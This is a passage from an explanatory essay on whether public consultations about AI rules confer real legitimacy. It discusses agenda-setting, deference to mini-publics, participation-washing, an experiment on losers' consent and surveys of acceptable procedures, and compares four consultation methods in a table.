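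Somebody has to set the agenda for public input, a problem that parliaments also face. A sponsor can let an outside committee vet the materials, as the Stanford forums do, or publish every statement that moderators remove. These measures make the existing questions fairer, but they don't help a participant who wants to ask a different one. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues describe a project in which people help to document datasets. They may improve the data, but they have little or no chance to discuss what the data are for, and someone could still use the resulting system to target refugees. To raise such concerns, participants would need the right to add items to the agenda, including whether to build the system at all.

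The sponsor can also ignore the answers. A government may reject its advisers' recommendations, sometimes rightly. OpenAI, for example, had a good reason for refusing to allow tailored political content. Requiring a sponsor to obey every result would be a mistake, but the sponsor could promise beforehand to respond publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date and explain any refusal. Participants and journalists could then judge the explanation.

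Participants have more power if they control something the sponsor needs. Survey respondents have no such leverage once they have submitted their answers. Birhane and colleagues describe how the Māori community in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori over ten days in 2018, enough to build spell-checkers and speech recognition. The community refused to give the recordings to companies and insisted that Māori build any technology based on them and benefit directly from it.

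### Deferring to people who took part

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont worries instead about the people who did not take part. In a 2015 paper, she considered mini-publics, such as citizens' juries and deliberative polls, in which a small group of citizens deliberates on an issue that affects everyone. She argued that using them widely to shape public policy would make the political system less legitimate, even though their members are better informed than most voters.

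Meta's 2023 forum shows the difficulty. American participants there turned against letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Suppose an American who wasn't there still supports the practice. If Meta follows the participants, it does the opposite of what she wants because other people changed their minds, and she has to trust that she would have changed hers too, which Lafont calls blind deference.

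Lafont (2017) argues that if citizens vote on a mini-public's recommendation without knowing the reasons for it, their uninformed opinions decide the matter and the benefit of deliberation is lost. But if the mini-public decides, everyone else has to defer to it.

One reply is that deference is unavoidable and need not be blind. Nobody can think through every rule they live under, and most people already defer to doctors and to friends who follow politics. An outsider could reasonably trust a forum if she knew who had taken part, what they had read, and why people like her had changed their minds. A list of reasons, like the one N-Reasons produces, would help her more than a percentage. This reply works for people who have time to read the reasons, but not for someone who reads them and remains unconvinced.

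In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont defends using mini-publics to encourage wider participation instead of giving them power to decide. Passages from her book in *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024) describe one such use, in which a minority challenges the current majority by pointing out that a mini-public's considered opinion differs from the majority's. A privacy group could use the forum's result in this way to demand that Meta and the wider public reconsider what chatbots remember. The result would start a debate, but nobody would have to defer to it. This seems the most suitable role for most current exercises, given how few people take part and how the organisers recruit them.

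### Majorities that support discrimination

In the shopping-centre example, a flawless consultation would have shown that most residents wanted cameras to keep homeless people out, and the policy would still have been unjust. Gabriel accepts that technology may need built-in limits to prevent oppressive practices, even those that most of a society supports. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same.

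Democracies deal with this problem by giving people rights that a majority can't vote away. Public input could work within similar limits, and CREP tries to provide them by testing judgements against ethical theories. Human rights could also provide such limits. Gabriel points out that rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give designers more guidance but have less support.

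Somebody also has to enforce the limits. If a company's own ethicists decide which popular views to exclude, the company still has the final say. The homeless people would be safer with a court or regulator that could order the shopping centre to remove the cameras.

### Participation washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of participation to make a project look more just than it is. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or solve a website's picture puzzles do work that improves AI systems, often without pay or even their knowledge. Consultation is a short project in which experts hear from the people affected. It can become an empty formality, as when a city requires workshops before it approves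 a building and the developers ignore what residents tell them. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides, which Sloane and colleagues think is very difficult for a company that wants to sell one product everywhere.

By this standard, Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's exercise were consultations. The answers from OpenAI's participants also became a useful dataset for studying models.

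A more serious danger is that a company will cite its consultation as a reason it doesn't need regulation. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics." Citizens have a right to hold decision-makers to account, while participants have only the role the organiser gives them. In *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues similarly criticise technology companies for using the language of democracy without considering how to ensure collective governance.

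These are good reasons not to treat a consultation as a substitute for law, but consulting people is still worthwhile. If no law covers how a chatbot should answer a hint about suicide, its developer has to decide, and will probably decide better after listening to the public. Sloane and colleagues argue mainly from experience in fields such as urban planning and international development, so they don't show that consultations about AI have delayed any regulation. Outsiders can look for warning signs, such as a company publishing only the results it likes or citing its consultation when it lobbies against a law on the same subject.

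### Using the institutions that already exist

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that such participation doesn't meet any real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it causes injustices of its own. He also thinks it is morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that worry its supporters. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

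The argument for relying on existing public bodies rather than separate forums is strong where those bodies already have the power to act. If a city council licenses driverless taxis, residents may gain more from a council that publishes its draft rules and answers objections than from an online forum. A forum also costs money, and people with two jobs may not have a weekend to spare for it.

This argument is less convincing where existing institutions have little reach. A Brazilian who uses an American company's chatbot can't vote in American elections, and few parliaments will debate whether a chatbot may write a leaflet about bus fares for pensioners. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks but warn against dismissing it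 too soon.

A decision probably needs more legitimacy when it gives someone more power or when people can't easily avoid it. A person who dislikes one chatbot's jokes can use another, but a welfare claimant can't choose a different agency. Gabriel also suggests that AI systems that make decisions on a national or international scale may need democratic endorsement, while less powerful forms of AI may not.

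### An experiment in which everyone loses

The hardest test of perceived legitimacy is whether the losing side accepts the result, which political scientists call losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to increase it.

They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies, and aimed for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Some had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and their views on work. Some saw a map of other people's views. This produced four groups:

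| | Saw the map | Did not see the map |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI interview | 42 | 48 |
| No interview | 44 | 47 |

Everyone filled in a survey and then voted on three proposals: to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, to use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and to strongly favour domestic applicants over foreign ones. The map showed each interviewee as a small figure, placed according to how strongly a language model predicted that person would support the proposal. Participants had to open the profiles of three people with different views, which described their lives and included recordings from their interviews. Everyone then saw the result, which always went against their vote, and completed a second survey.

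Among people who had not been interviewed, seeing the map raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it was made by 0.77. They were also more willing to abide by the decision (0.34) and felt more strongly that their voice had counted (0.29), though neither effect quite reached the usual level of statistical significance. The map had no detectable effect on their support for the policies.

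The map raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues estimate that its effect was 0.53 standard deviations smaller for them, which leaves 0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18. Perhaps people who had spent 45 minutes explaining their views took defeat harder. The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but this comparison is less reliable. The interviewees had agreed to return a week later, while the researchers recruited the other groups separately, so the groups may have differed in patience or interest from the start.

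Fulay and colleagues also held 22 follow-up interviews. Many people who had not seen the map described the process as opaque, and one who had neither the map nor the AI interview called it "some bull". Some participants wanted a justification beyond majority support. One who had seen the map complained that "the majority supported this" was not a reason, because it didn't explain whether the policy would be good for business.

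### Why trust is not enough

Fulay and colleagues wanted every participant to be on the losing side, so they chose each person's result themselves instead of holding a vote, then selected a set of profiles to match it. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a group that mostly opposed it and were told the proposal had failed, while opponents saw a group that mostly supported it and were told it had passed. Two people could therefore have seen opposite results for the same proposal and both come away trusting the process more.

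This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but it also shows that the display can increase trust even when the procedure has no influence on the decision. One participant praised the map for showing how people had voted, but it showed a model's predictions for a deliberately unbalanced group. Those predictions matched people's stated views 82% of the time on average. Another participant correctly suspected that the percentages were not real, but was reassured by hearing their own recording, which was genuine.

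Perceived legitimacy is better evidence of actual legitimacy if people would notice when something had gone wrong. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a study by Lee and colleagues of an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer. It did seem fairer when the group could discuss the result and change it, although 80% of groups left it unchanged. These groups had tried the alternatives, so they had better grounds for thinking the division fair than someone who had only seen an attractive map. Researchers could test a public consultation similarly by following the votes in some groups, ignoring them in others, and letting participants inspect the count. If trust were equally high in both sets of groups, it would not be evidence that the votes mattered.

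Perceived legitimacy is still useful, because people may refuse to comply with a decision they reject. But it can be lower or higher than the decision deserves. Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI. A better display of public input might double that figure without giving anyone more control over the companies.

### Which procedures people say they would accept

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* reports surveys on the related question of how society should settle moral disagreements. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 American workers whether a good social policy is one produced by, for example, a representative body, a debate between well-intentioned experts, or long thought about the issue. Participants disagreed strongly about questions such as abortion, but on average they approved of most of the procedures. They still approved when they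 imagined a future society of intelligent, well-meaning people in which the procedure led to the opposite of their own view on abortion.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that people can agree on a procedure when they can't agree on an answer. Most participants expected each procedure to bring society somewhat closer to their own views, and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Participants also lost nothing by accepting a hypothetical decision that went against them. The question was about what makes a policy good, and someone can think that experts would write the best policy without thinking that experts have a right to impose it.

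In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to make participants less likely to approve. Approval fell when the decision-makers had different political or moral views from the participant, and when the survey reminded participants that people have flaws. It fell much further when the decision-makers were benevolent AI systems instead of benevolent humans. People who would accept a human procedure for setting AI's rules might therefore reject the same procedure if an AI system ran it.

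### Six conditions applied to four methods

The objections suggest six questions to ask about any method. CREP's column describes the full procedure as its creators propose it.

| | N-Reasons | CREP | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is represented? | Mostly volunteers and students | The wider public, if the samples are good | US adults who already followed news about AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English |
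| Who sets the agenda? | Researchers | Policymakers and researchers | Researchers, though participants could add statements | OpenAI |
| Do participants exchange reasons? | Yes, in writing, but they can't reply | Only in juries or assemblies | No | No, they gave reasons but didn't see other people's |
| Do they check the result? | No | Not required | No | No |
| Must the sponsor answer? | No decision follows | Yes, if the policymakers are accountable | No | No, though it published some responses |
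| Can people challenge the decision? | No decision follows | Yes, through the democratic process | No formal route | They can send feedback, but OpenAI decides |

Adding up the good answers to rank the methods would be a mistake, because their results are used differently. N-Reasons does well on the exchange of reasons and badly on representation, but nobody has to obey its results, so its weaknesses matter mainly to researchers. Collective Constitutional AI trained an experimental model. OpenAI's exercise contributed to rules for products that people use, so it needs better answers to these questions than the other two.

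OpenAI could easily make some improvements, such as letting participants review draft rules or promising to answer every proposal with broad support. Giving outsiders a real way to challenge a rule is harder, because OpenAI would still make the final decision if it appointed the complaints panel and could overrule it. CREP does better here only because it passes its recommendation to an existing democratic process. In a country without fair elections, its last two answers would be no better than OpenAI's.

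### Decisions that need an accountable body

These methods can reveal arguments that experts have missed, or show where people disagree, without having any political authority. A company can also use public input alone to choose among options that are lawful, reversible and easy to avoid, for example when deciding whether an AI agent's memory is on by default. The company has the right to design its own product within the law, and consulting people helps it use that right well.

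Some decisions bind people who can't opt out, such as a law requiring chatbots to report crimes to the police or a rule that software decides welfare claims. Birhane and colleagues think that matters of significant public concern and the coercive enforcement of law require stronger forms of legitimacy than participation can provide. An elected legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, should make these decisions. The legislature could still commission a public forum on crime reporting and publish the participants' reasons alongside a draft law. People would also need a way to appeal in individual cases. If the software wrongly rejects a claim, an official or a court should have the power to reopen it, however many people supported using the software.

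Elected bodies have serious faults of their own. An essay published by Publix discusses the common worry that democracies are slow, vulnerable to misinformation and prone to ignoring experts. Voters can at least replace a legislature that handles AI badly, but not a company's board or a survey panel.

Legitimacy is hardest to establish across borders, because no electorate includes everyone who uses a popular chatbot. National laws can cover much of what the chatbot does in each country, but Gabriel argues that governing a territory doesn't in itself give someone the right to decide how AI is used there. If a dictatorship ordered a company to have its chatbot report users who criticise the government, the company should refuse. It could defend its refusal by appealing to human rights, even though no voters had authorised it.
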